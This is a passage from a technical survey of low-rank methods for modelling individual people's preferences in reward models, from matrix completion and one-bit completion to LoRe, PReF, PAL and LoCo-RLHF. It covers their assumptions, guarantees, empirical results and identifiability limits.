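Coherence is defined the same way for columns. It is 1 when every row has an equal share of the components and n/r when one row has a component to itself. If a table's only component is a taste that 20 of 1,000 annotators share equally, each of them has a squared entry of 1/20. The coherence is then 50, and Recht's bound is at least 50 times what it would be for a taste that everyone shared. Recht's theorem also limits how the row and column patterns line up, but *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) shows that this condition is unnecessary.

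Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues argue that even the first condition matters only for exceptional tables. These tables contain large blocks of exact zeros, and changing those zeros by tiny random amounts while keeping the rank low makes every cell informative again. This is correct for exact numbers but helps little with human answers. A leaning of 0.001 changes the chance of a choice from 50% to 50.025%, and we could not distinguish that from no leaning with any realistic number of clicks. A taste confined to a few people or a few questions is therefore hard to recover in practice.

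### Alternating between people and comparisons

Minimising the nuclear norm means working with all ten million cells. A cheaper approach keeps only the user weights and component values, about 66,000 numbers in our example:

1. Choose a rank and make a starting guess at the components.
2. Hold the components fixed and find the weights that best fit each annotator's answers. This is a separate small problem for each person, with only six unknowns.
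3. Hold the weights fixed and find the component values that best fit the answers to each comparison.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Jain, Netrapalli and Sanghavi (2012), in *Low-rank Matrix Completion using Alternating Minimization*, note that this method was a major part of the winning entry in the Netflix Challenge, a contest to predict film ratings. The combined problem isn't convex, so the alternation could settle on the wrong table. Jain and colleagues gave the first proof that it finds the right table under conditions similar to those for the nuclear norm, and that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Hardt (2013), in *Understanding Alternating Minimization for Matrix Completion*, greatly reduced the number of cells such a proof requires and extended it to tables that are only close to low-rank.

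### One-bit answers

Both methods so far assume that the known cells contain leanings. Applying them directly to clicks would mean looking for a low-rank table of answers, which may not exist even when the leanings are low-rank. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, look for the leanings that make the observed clicks most probable. With X as the estimated table, they solve

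```
maximise    the sum of log P(observed answer | X(i, j)) over the filled cells
subject to  the nuclear norm of X ≤ α√(rmn)
            every cell of X between −α and α
```

P can be the Bradley-Terry probability. Any table of rank r with no leaning larger than α meets the first limit, as do many tables that are only approximately low-rank. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the filled cells to make the observed answers more probable, then reduces all the singular values by the same amount, stopping each at zero, until their sum is within the limit. This second step removes weak components and also changes the empty cells, so one person's answer affects the predictions for others.

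Recovering people's leanings from their choices only works if they are somewhat inconsistent. If Ana always picked the response she leaned towards, leanings of 0.1 and 10 would produce the same clicks, and even a full table of answers would fit many very different sets of leanings. With Bradley-Terry noise, she goes against a weak leaning more often than a strong one, so her choices carry information about strength. Too much noise makes the answers almost random. Davenport and colleagues simulated tables with 500 rows and columns and found large errors when noise was very low or very high.

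They prove that, with N random answers, the mean squared error per cell is at most a constant times √(r(m + n)/N). Because of the square root, halving this bound takes four times as many answers. The constant grows roughly exponentially with α, since people with strong leanings rarely reverse their choices. For moderate leanings, their comparison with noisy numerical answers shows that "almost nothing is lost by quantizing to a single bit".

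Other papers strengthen or relax the assumptions. *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint* (Bhaskar and Javanmard, 2015) fixes the rank exactly and obtains an error that falls faster as the table grows, if the share of filled cells stays constant. *A Max-Norm Constrained Minimization Approach to 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2013) allows some cells to be more likely than others to be filled. This is more realistic, but it doesn't cover cases where the answer itself affects whether it is missing.

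Davenport and colleagues also tested their method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, using about 100,000 ratings by 1,000 people. They reduced each rating to above or below the average, trained on 95,000 and predicted the rest. One-bit completion was right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard method trained on the original one-to-five ratings. They attribute the difference to the standard method treating a 5 as an exact score, when the person's enthusiasm might go beyond the scale. The test supports using a model that suits the type of answer. It is weaker evidence that the method captures personal taste, because a film's popularity would also help to predict its ratings, and the comparison doesn't include a prediction based on popularity alone.

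### Recovering each person's ranking

*Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) applies low-rank methods to choices between pairs. Its table of scores, X, has a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The chance that user i prefers item j to item k is the Bradley-Terry probability for the user's leaning, X(i, j) − X(i, k). This table needs far fewer columns than one with a column for each pair, since 1,682 films form 1.4 million pairs, and every choice involving a film helps to estimate that film's column. The column of leanings for a pair is the difference between two item columns, so if the scores have rank r, the leanings have rank r or less.

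Park and colleagues first find the scores that best fit the choices while limiting the nuclear norm. For m users and n items, they prove that about r(1 + n/m) log²(m + n) random comparisons per user are enough, and that no method can succeed in general with fewer than about r(1 + n/m). With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and rank six, and ignoring constants, the lower figure is again 66 and the upper one is about 5,700. By their estimate, learning each user's ranking separately would take about 550,000. The guarantee covers the average error over all users and pairs, so errors could still be large for a few people.

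AltSVM is an alternating method for large datasets. It follows the four steps above, except that it fits the item values before the user weights and uses a different penalty for each choice. The penalty is zero if the preferred item leads by at least 1, and otherwise it is the square of the shortfall. With this penalty, each of the two fitting steps becomes a support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two classes.

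Park and colleagues turned film ratings into choices by assuming that people prefer whichever film they rated higher, and they ignored ties. They then compared AltSVM with a single ranking for everyone. The score below, NDCG@10, measures how close the top ten films in a predicted ranking come to the best possible ten, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Dataset | Ratings per user | AltSVM | One ranking for everyone |
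|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 20 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| | 50 | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| | 100 | 0.790 | 0.748 |
| MovieLens, 10 million ratings | 20 | 0.706 | 0.726 |
| | 50 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| | 100 | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Netflix | 20 | 0.713 | 0.761 |
| | 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| | 100 | 0.801 | 0.766 |

With 20 ratings per user, the personalised rankings were worse than the shared one on all three datasets. Twenty ratings contain far more information than 20 comparisons, since they form up to 190 pairs. When Park and colleagues limited AltSVM to as many comparisons as there were ratings, it did worse than the shared ranking on Netflix even with 100 comparisons per user. That test probably put AltSVM at a disadvantage, because they appear to have fitted the shared ranking to all the pairs. Still, the results show that a low-rank model can do worse than a shared ranking when each person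 gives few answers, even with tens of thousands of users.

This approach can work without the Bradley-Terry formula. *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings* (Gunasekar and Koyejo, 2016) fits the order of the items directly and keeps only the low-rank assumption. *Nonparametric Preference Completion* (2017) describes a method that drops the low-rank assumption too. To predict whether someone prefers one item to another, the method takes a vote among the users whose known rankings are most similar to that person's, and it guesses at random if there are no suitable users.

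### Completing one ranking for everyone

Some work on language models completes a different low-rank table, with a row and a column for each response to one prompt. Each cell contains the probability that one response beats another. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses such a table to repair preference data with missing or maliciously altered comparisons. If all the choices follow a single Bradley-Terry model, converting the probabilities to score differences gives r(i) − r(j) in each cell, and the resulting table has rank at most two, however many responses there are. This rank doesn't measure how many different tastes the annotators have, because the table has no rows for people.

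In one test, Nguyen and colleagues took 15 responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii and had GPT-4 Turbo rank them. They filled a table with the resulting probabilities and deleted some of the 105 comparisons. Without corrupted data, their method recovered the table perfectly from about 60% of the comparisons. This is well above the minimum. Because the cells contained exact probabilities, 14 comparisons linking all the responses in a chain would determine every other difference by addition.

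The method treats cells that don't fit the low-rank pattern as corrupted, which is risky when people disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators always rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D and the rest always rank them in reverse. The pooled probability of preferring the earlier letter is then 70% for every pair, and the table has rank four even though no answers were corrupted. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one underlying ranking and might filter out minority groups, and they suggest reviewing the cells it changes. Recovering what different people want requires the table with a row for each annotator.

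### When the columns don't overlap

Completing that table requires answers from at least r people in every column, and from more than r in some. Most preference datasets don't meet this condition. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so every column has only one answer. Any set of user weights can fit such data perfectly, because we can choose each column's component values to match its one answer.

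A simple count leads to the same conclusion. The table below compares the number of answers with the number of unknowns at rank six, for PRISM and three other tables from the same two research projects:

| | Rows | Columns | Answers | Unknowns at rank six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, by rated turn | 1,396 | 27,172 | 27,172 | 171,372 |
| PRISM, by language model | 1,246 | 21 | about 17,400 | 7,566 |
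| Community Alignment, shared prompts | up to 3,603 | 2,582 | at least 25,820 | up to 37,074 |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 | 60 | 300,000 | 90,324 |

If each rated turn is treated as a separate item, PRISM has too few answers to fit even a rank-one model, which would have 28,567 unknowns. Grouping turns with the same prompt doesn't solve this, because the participants still judged different responses. For example, 14 participants asked whether God exists, but each received newly generated replies from a random selection of models.

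PRISM contains a table we could complete, of participants' ratings of models. Kirk and colleagues report that the average participant in a balanced subset of 1,246 people rated 14 of the 21 models, so two-thirds of the table is filled. But completing it would estimate how much each person likes each model overall, not which response they would prefer. The ratings also depend on the conversation. For example, zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations where participants could choose any topic.

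The most complete table comes from a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside Community Alignment. They recruited 15,000 people in five countries and showed each of them 20 prompts, chosen at random from a set of 60. Everyone who saw a prompt picked their favourite of the same four responses, translated into their own language. A third of the table is therefore filled, with about 5,000 answers per column, and the gaps are random. This is more than enough data to complete the table at rank six. However, two of the four responses to each prompt represented opposite ends of a value dimension that the researchers chose in advance, so any components would partly reflect that choice.

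Even a perfectly completed table would cover only 60 prompts. A chatbot keeps receiving new prompts, and each adds an empty column that completion can't fill. Bose and colleagues point out that listing every possible item in advance is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and texts of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 9,000 digits. The alternative is to calculate a column's component values from the text of the prompt and responses, so that answers about one text help predict answers about others.

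## Reward models built from shared components

A reward model built from shared components replaces each column of the preference table with a calculation. A network takes a prompt and a response and returns a short list of numbers, one for each basis reward function. A person's score for the response is a weighted sum of those numbers, using that person's user weights. The network accepts any text, so the model can score responses to prompts that nobody has judged.

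### From columns to functions

With B basis reward functions R₁ to R_B, person i's reward for response a to prompt x is

```
r(i, x, a) = w(i, 1) R₁(x, a) + … + w(i, B) R_B(x, a)
```

The score table for any set of prompts still has rank at most B, but its component values now come from the text, so a new column adds no unknowns.

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, starts from an existing reward model, which turns each prompt-response pair into 4,096 numbers, called features, and combines them into a single score. LoRe freezes the features and learns B ways of combining them, called basis functions. Each basis function takes 4,096 numbers, and each person has B weights. With six basis functions and the 643 PRISM participants in the training set, LoRe learns a total of 28,434 numbers.

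Those participants supplied an average of 3.84 training examples each, or about 2,470 in all, so there are more than eleven unknowns per example. Very different basis functions could fit these examples equally well, and which ones training finds depends heavily on the frozen features. If LoRe predicts well from so little data, that is probably due in large part to what the original reward model had already learned.

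The method therefore requires both that preferences be low-rank and that the features capture the qualities people disagree about. A reward model trained on pooled judgements may have kept little information about qualities that don't matter to the average annotator. Bose and colleagues suggest two more flexible versions, one that adds a small network on top of the features and one that also adjusts the earlier layers.

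Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train the whole network on annotators' comparisons. Their Reward Feature Model (RFM) is a small language model with its last layer replaced by one output per basis function. They tested it on simulated users who liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. RFM reached 71% accuracy with 32 learned features. When they instead took the 1,024 features of a pooled reward model and fitted new weights to ten answers from each user, accuracy was 63%, the same as for the pooled model.

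Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between people can't capture their differences. But ten answers are also far too few to set 1,024 weights, which could explain the result even if the features contained the necessary information. LoRe avoids this second problem by using everyone's answers to reduce the thousands of features to a few basis functions, so each person needs only a few weights.

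### Fitting the weights and the basis together

LoRe learns the basis functions and the training users' weights by minimising one loss. If D(i) is the set of person i's comparisons, n(i) is their number, and a is the chosen response in each:

```
minimise    Σ over people i of (1/n(i)) × Σ over D(i) of
            log(1 + exp(−w(i) · (R(x, a) − R(x, b))))
subject to  every weight ≥ 0, and each person's weights add up to 1
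```

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with a personal score in place of the shared one. Dividing by n(i) gives each person the same total influence, however many questions they answered. For a new user, LoRe freezes the basis functions and minimises the same loss over that person's weights alone.

The constraint means that each person's reward function is a mixture of the basis functions. If every basis function favours the first response, LoRe predicts that everybody will lean towards it. Barreto and colleagues point out that this slightly restricts what the model can represent. For example, a mixture of a brevity function and a formality function can't represent Ana's preferences, because her weights were 2 on brevity and −1 on formality, and mixture weights can't be negative.

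Other basis functions would solve this. If LoRe learned three functions that score responses exactly as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, it could represent all three and anyone whose tastes fall inside the triangle between them. Someone who likes brevity and dislikes formality even more than Ana does would fall outside it, and LoRe would have to treat them as less extreme than they are. If LoRe were trained on only these three people, nothing in the data would favor a larger triangle. But the constraint also stops a new user's weights from becoming extreme when there are only a few answers to fit.

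PReF, from Shenfeld and colleagues, allows any weights, positive or negative, and penalises large ones. It also addresses a difficulty that both methods face. As with alternating minimisation, the combined problem isn't convex, so training can settle on a poor solution. PReF therefore calculates a starting point from the table of answers:

1. Arrange the answers as a table A of zeros and ones, with a row for each person.
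2. Find the B strongest components with a singular value decomposition, A ≈ UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. Use UΣ^½ as the initial user weights and Σ^½Vᵀ as the initial component values of the comparisons.
3. Train the network to predict those component values from the text, using squared error.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together to minimise

```
Σ over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−w(i) · (R(x, a) − R(x, b))))
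  + c × Σ over people i of ‖w(i)‖²
```

The first three steps give only a rough starting point because they decompose people's answers, while the model describes their leanings, and the two can have very different ranks. The last step uses the right formula for choices and can correct some of this error. The singular value decomposition also needs several people's answers to each comparison, so PReF could not use PRISM without simulated judgements. LoRe does not start with this decomposition, so it can use PRISM directly.

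Shenfeld and colleagues tested both the starting point and the penalty by training ten models on the same data with different random seeds. Without the singular value decomposition as a starting point, performance varied much more between runs, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also made the results less consistent. A good result from a single run of a model like this could therefore be partly luck.

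The penalty can't settle the scale of the weights by itself. Doubling every basis function and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and training could in principle keep doing this forever. It probably works because PReF starts with the scale split evenly between weights and basis functions, and stops after 500 or 1,000 steps. (Other changes to the basis also leave every prediction unchanged, which matters when people try to interpret the components.)

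RFM has the same structure as PReF, and the two groups developed it independently. Barreto and colleagues prefer a weighted sum of rewards mainly because methods already exist for steering a language model with one, so a new user's weights can change the model's responses without retraining it. The weighted sum also makes fitting a new user an ordinary logistic regression, which is a convex problem. Developers can add their own basis functions, for example for safety or factual accuracy.

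Bose and colleagues show that the basis can also consist of language models. Each of B models is tuned towards a different reward. A response's basis score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original model, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The user weights combine these scores in the same way.

### Fitting one new user

Suppose training has produced two basis functions, one for brevity and one for formality, and a new user called Dana answers four questions. The table shows how the first response differs from the second on each function:

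| Comparison | Difference in brevity | Difference in formality | Dana picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | First |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | First |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | First |

If her weights are u on brevity and v on formality, her leanings are u, v, u + v and u − v. She picked the second response in comparison 2, so the sign of v changes in the loss:

```
log(1 + exp(−u)) + log(1 + exp(v)) + log(1 + exp(−(u + v)))
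  + log(1 + exp(−(u − v))) + (β/2)(u² + v²)
```

With β = 0.5, the loss is smallest at u = 1.31 and v = −0.46, which means Dana likes brevity and somewhat dislikes formality. The fitted model assigns probabilities of 79%, 61%, 70% and 86% to the four choices she made.

On a new prompt, the first response is briefer than the second by 1 and more formal by 2. Her predicted leaning is 1.31 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.39, so the model predicts a 60% chance that she picks the first response. The pooled model of Ana, Ben and Chloe, with a weight of about 0.5 on each quality, would predict 82%.

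Dana's four answers are better evidence of the direction of her preferences than of their strength. They are all consistent with weights of 2 and −1, and equally with 200 and −100, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. Reducing β to 0.1 gives weights of 2.64 and −1.07. This raises the new prediction only from 60% to 62%, but it raises the probability for comparison 1 from 79% to 93%. The model's confidence about a new user therefore depends largely on the developer's choice of penalty.

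LoRe doesn't allow negative weights. With the same two basis functions, its best fit to these answers is a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on formality, which predicts a 73% chance for the new comparison. To represent Dana's dislike of formality, LoRe would need a basis function that rewards informality, and it would learn one only if the training data included people who prefer informality.

### Ideal points and prototypes

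A reward model can also represent each person by what they would like best. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. It places responses and each person's ideal point in the same space, and the person prefers whichever response is closer to that point. If people differ only in how long they like answers to be, the space has one dimension.

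PAL has two versions. In PAL-A, a network f places responses in a space where nearby responses are ones that people would consider similar. Each person's ideal point p(i) is a mixture of K shared points, called prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The leaning towards a over b is the difference in squared distance:

```
‖f(x, b) − f(p(i))‖² − ‖f(x, a) − f(p(i))‖²
  = ‖f(x, b)‖² − ‖f(x, a)‖² + 2 f(p(i)) · (f(x, a) − f(x, b))
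```

The second line shows that this is also a low-rank model of leanings. Its first two terms are the same for everyone, and the last is a weighted sum with one component for each dimension of the space. A space of d dimensions therefore gives a table of leanings with rank at most d + 1, which is two if only length matters. (The earlier ideal-length table had rank three because it compared every answer with a refusal that everyone scored the same, and such a refusal has no position on a scale of length.)

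PAL-A's own low-rank assumption applies to the table of ideal points, whose rank is at most K. If f is linear, the leanings also have rank at most K. But Chen and colleagues use a two-layer network, which can turn the line between two prototypes into a curve that spans every dimension. The version of PAL that Bose and colleagues tested used a 512-dimensional space, so the leanings could have up to 513 components even with two prototypes. The number of prototypes in PAL-A is therefore not comparable with the number of basis functions in LoRe.

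PAL-B lets what a person wants depend on the prompt. Each prototype is now a function g that takes the prompt and returns a direction, and a response scores highly if it points the same way. The score is

```
r(i, x, a) = w(i, 1) f(a) · g₁(x) + … + w(i, K) f(a) · g_K(x)
```

This is a weighted sum of K basis reward functions, and Bose and colleagues note that it is a special case of their model. It is less general because it processes the prompt and response separately before comparing them.

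Both versions learn the prototypes from all users' comparisons and then fit only K weights for each new user. Until a new user has answered something, the average weights of the existing users serve as a default. As in LoRe, neither version can accurately represent users whose preferences lie outside the range of the prototypes.

### Weights from personal characteristics

LoRe, PReF, RFM and PAL all learn a person's weights from that person's answers. LoCo-RLHF, which Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose, predicts them from characteristics such as age and education. If z is a person's list of characteristics and φ(x, a) is the list of features of a prompt and response, the reward is

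```
r(z, x, a) = zᵀ Θ φ(x, a)
```

Θ is a matrix with a row for each characteristic and a column for each text feature. Each entry is the amount by which one characteristic changes the value of one feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of explaining what a star is to a young child and to someone interested in science. An entry linking age to the complexity of an explanation could represent the difference.

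In LoCo-RLHF, Θ has low rank. The model uses a person's characteristics to compute a few weights, then applies those weights to a few combinations of text features. With 20 characteristics, 4,096 text features and a rank of three, the low rank reduces the number of unknowns from 81,920 to 12,339. The score table also has rank at most three, but LoCo-RLHF makes the stronger assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same preferences.

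This approach requires no comparisons from a new user. It also helps when the people who use a model differ from its annotators. Lee and colleagues imagine a model trained on college students' judgements but used by preschool children. If developers know the likely characteristics of the new users, they can choose responses that suit that population, even without knowing who is asking.

The fitting method first estimates a low-rank Θ from part of the data, then uses the rest to fit a smaller model restricted to the important directions. It adds a penalty that keeps the two factors of Θ balanced in size, which prevents the runaway rescaling that PReF's penalty allows. It chooses responses by their lowest plausible reward rather than their estimated reward, so it avoids responses that look good only because there is little data about similar ones.

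Lee and colleagues tested this on PersonalLLM, but they used random numbers for the users' characteristics and built the matrix connecting those characteristics to preferences themselves. The test therefore doesn't show that age or education predicts what real people want.

### Low-rank preferences and LoRA

The term "low-rank" also appears in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune networks. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-eight update needs 65,536 numbers, while changing every entry would need about 16.8 million.

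LoRA's use of low-rank weight updates is unrelated to whether people's preferences are low-rank. A pooled reward model trained with LoRA still gives a preference table of rank one. LoRe also does not need LoRA, because its simplest version leaves the network unchanged. Bose and colleagues mention LoRA only as an efficient way to adjust the earlier layers.

Shared low-rank adaptation combines the two ideas. It gives each person an update to the network but makes one of the two thin matrices common to everyone:

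```
weights for person i = original weights + C A(i)
```

All users share C, and each user i has their own A(i). The low-rank assumption is that everyone's updates, placed side by side, form a low-rank matrix. If only the last layer changes and it produces a single score, A(i) is a short list of numbers and the model becomes a shared score plus a weighted sum of basis functions. Changing earlier layers is more flexible, because the later layers can transform the update's effect in complicated ways. But A(i) is then much larger. In the example above, it would have 32,768 numbers, far more than a few answers can determine.

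The methods make these assumptions:

| Method | What represents a person | What has low rank |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | The score table |
| PReF and RFM | Weights of any sign | The score table |
| PAL-A | A mixture of prototype points | The table of ideal points |
| PAL-B | A mixture of prototype functions | The score table |
| LoCo-RLHF | Recorded characteristics | The matrix linking characteristics to text features |
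| Shared low-rank adaptation | A personal part of a network update | The matrix of everyone's updates |
| LoRA alone | Nothing | The change to the network |

### What the guarantees promise

Barreto and colleagues ask how well a model's loss on the training annotators predicts its loss on the whole population. Suppose m annotators each answer n questions, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

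```
|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))]
where g = ln(2/δ)
```

V₁ is how much the loss varies between questions for the same person, averaged over people. V₂ is how much people's average losses differ from one another. More questions per person reduce only the effect of V₁, while more people reduce the effect of both. If V₁ is 0.04 and V₂ is 0.01, the bounds at 95% confidence are:

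| Annotators | Answers from each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of annotators. If m is fixed, the bound stays above zero however many answers each annotator gives. A thousand people giving one answer each provide a better guarantee than a hundred people giving unlimited answers.

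Developers still need several answers from each person, because one answer isn't enough to determine how someone combines several basis functions. To apply the result to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of user weights as part of the model, so each annotator must supply enough answers to fit those weights in addition to the n answers that the formula counts. The result suggests that, once each person has answered enough questions to fit their weights, recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people more questions.

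The result also assumes that annotators are a random sample of future users, which crowdworkers may not be. It applies to any model that uses the annotator's identity, so it isn't evidence for low-rank models in particular.

A second version covers the model that training selects and adds a term for the number of meaningfully different models training could have chosen. The paper's only general limit on that number has an exponent containing the number of people times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For language models, this makes the bound far too large for estimating how many annotators a developer needs, though it still shows how the error changes with m and n. The paper also derives a more explicit bound for logistic regression, but that model adds the user's features to the text's features without multiplying them, so it can't represent a person who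 puts unusual weight on some quality of the text.

Chen and colleagues prove that sharing prototypes reduces the number of comparisons PAL needs from each person, both for people in the training data and for new users. This is because a new user has K weights, of which K − 1 are free, while an ideal point learned from scratch could have thousands of coordinates. The guarantee for new users assumes the shared parts have already been learned. The theory covers only one of the two versions of PAL, with the network f replaced by a single linear layer, so it does not cover the two-layer networks in their experiments.

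Lee and colleagues bound how much reward LoCo-RLHF loses compared with the best possible choice of responses. With p characteristics, q text features, rank r and N comparisons, the loss is at most a constant times

```
C × √(((p + q)r + log(1/δ)) / N)
```

C is larger when the training data contains little information about the responses the best policy would choose. Without the low-rank assumption, pq replaces (p + q)r. In the example with 20 characteristics, 4,096 features and rank three, the low-rank bound reaches the same value with between six and seven times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants and the smaller logarithmic term.

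Three conditions limit this guarantee:

- The features and the entries of Θ must be bounded, because near-certain choices reveal little about strength, as in one-bit completion.
- The comparisons must vary in every combination of personal characteristics and text features. Showing varied questions to varied people at random is enough, but data in which people choose their own questions might not be.
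- The algorithm must start close to the right Θ. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from an estimate that ignores the low-rank structure, which is reliable when there is plenty of data. But the low-rank assumption is most valuable when data is scarce, and then this starting point is least reliable.

### Alternatives to fixed components

Variational preference learning (VPL) dates from 2024, before LoRe and PReF, and doesn't assume that a user's preferences are a sum of shared components. As Bose and colleagues describe it, one network encodes a user's past comparisons as a list of numbers, called a latent code. A second network computes a score from this code and the features of a prompt and response. Adding random noise to the code during training encourages the second network to give sensible scores for codes between those of the training users.

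The score can depend on the code in any way the second network can learn. A weighted sum needs more than one component to describe people who differ only in their ideal length, but a latent code would need only a single number. VPL also needs no fitting for a new user, because the first network calculates the code directly.

However, the first network must have learned how to interpret comparisons from people like the new user. LoRe and PReF instead fit new weights for each person, so every additional answer can change them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated users, VPL was about as good as PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten, while PReF continued to improve. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL gained little from extra answers. Both groups were comparing VPL with their own methods, but their agreement makes the pattern more credible.

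P-GenRM, the generative reward model that writes a description of each user, relies even less on fixed components. Its designers argue that a small, fixed set of principles oversimplifies preferences that change with the situation. The same person may want a short answer about code and a long one about history. P-GenRM therefore writes a new description of the user for each question.

This objection is partly right. Basis functions can depend on the prompt, so a single one could reward brevity for code and detail for history, but it fixes how these preferences go together. If some people want brevity in both subjects, some in neither and some in only one, the model needs two components. If there are many subjects and people's tastes in them are mostly unrelated, the model could need too many components to fit from a few answers. A written description can be specific to a subject without needing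 a component for it, but the model must then guess correctly what the person's earlier choices imply about the new situation.

Barreto and colleagues tested such guesses by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by each of their simulated users and asking which response the user would prefer next. Both models did no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the models applied their own standard of a good answer instead of using the examples. In a further test, the simulated user preferred whichever response GPT-4 rated more helpful. Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten.

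These were general-purpose models from 2024, whereas P-GenRM was trained specifically to infer preferences. The simulated tastes were also unusual, since few people choose answers by their proportion of vowels. Still, a generative model has to recognise a preference before it can describe it, while a basis function can capture any pattern in people's choices that is present in the text features, including one nobody could put into words.

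## What the answers cannot determine

More answers make an estimate more precise, but some facts about people would stay unknown even with unlimited answers. Such facts are not identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines identifiability by assuming that we know the exact probability of every answer. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it could produce those probabilities.

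Ana's leaning on a comparison is identifiable under the Bradley-Terry model because enough independent answers from her would reveal it as precisely as we like. Her score for a single response is not identifiable, since her choices depend only on the differences between scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy of adopting a convention, such as making the scores add up to zero. Any such convention works because it doesn't affect her choices. The other failures of identifiability are more serious because they affect things developers want to know.

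### What a component means

A factorisation P = WR has many equivalents. For any invertible matrix M,

```
WR = (W M⁻¹)(M R)
```

so we can mix the basis reward functions with M, undo the mixing in the user weights, and get the same table. Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences can be built from brevity and formality, or equally well from the sum and the difference of the two:

| | Brevity | Formality | Brevity plus formality | Brevity minus formality |
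|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Ben cares about two things if the basis is brevity and formality, but only one if the basis is their sum and difference. No answer from him or anyone else could be evidence for one description over the other.

Every version gives the same predictions, because each person's reward function is the same in all of them, but the distances between users' weights can differ. Ana's weights on brevity and formality are closer to Chloe's (a distance of 3.2) than to Ben's (3.6). If we divide the formality function by five and multiply everyone's weight on it by five, their preferences stay the same, but Ana's weights are now closer to Ben's (10.4) than to Chloe's (15.0). Grouping users by their predicted leanings on a fixed set of comparisons, rather than by their weights, avoids this problem.

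The penalty that Shenfeld and colleagues put on large weights in PReF doesn't determine the rotation, because rotating everyone's weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. A singular value decomposition usually gives a single version, but which one depends on the questions. With the three comparisons used so far, the strongest component is brevity plus formality. If the responses in most comparisons differed only in brevity, the strongest component would be mostly brevity, even with the same people.

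Requiring non-negative weights, as LoRe does, rules out many mixtures of the basis functions, but not all. If three basis functions form a triangle that contains everyone's preferences, any larger triangle around it fits equally well. We can get a unique answer by choosing the smallest triangle and assuming that some annotators sit at its corners. The basis functions are then the preferences of the most extreme annotators, each of which may combine several values.

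Sparsity is another possible repair. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested it on a reward model with several scoring functions, called experts, and a router, a small network that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. They added three training penalties: one for relying on many experts for a single prompt, one for using the experts unevenly overall, and one for correlation between the experts' judgements.

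They tested the penalties on questions about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without giving the model the topic labels. Without the penalties, the router spread its weight almost evenly over five experts, and only 61% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from that expert's main category. With the penalties, this rose to 85% and every category had an expert, but accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. Choosing between equivalent descriptions would not have lowered accuracy, so the penalties also changed the model's predictions.

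The separated experts were easier to recombine. When the researchers adapted the router to attributes such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples of each, average accuracy rose by 26 points, compared with 10 without the penalties. For the simulated users of PersonalLLM, the gain was only 2.5 points, but accuracy fell slightly without the penalties. This is a practical reason to prefer sparse components, but it doesn't show that they are values. Most of the experts corresponded to kinds of prompt, such as competition mathematics, rather than to the standards people use to judge the responses.

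Labels written by a language model have a similar weakness. GPT-4 named each of PReF's components from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. It could probably name brevity plus formality too, perhaps as "businesslike". That name would be accurate, but it wouldn't make the component more real than brevity. Wang and colleagues checked their own labels by having a second language model judge which new prompts fitted each description. These judgements had an average correlation of 0.38 with the router's weights, so the descriptions account for roughly 14% of the variation in the weights. The label for the expert on harmful or sexually explicit requests had a correlation of 0.62, but that expert was only 3 points more accurate on its prompts than the average expert. The mathematics expert's label had a lower correlation, 0.42, but that expert was 32 points more accurate than average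 on its prompts.

### Strong preferences and careful answers

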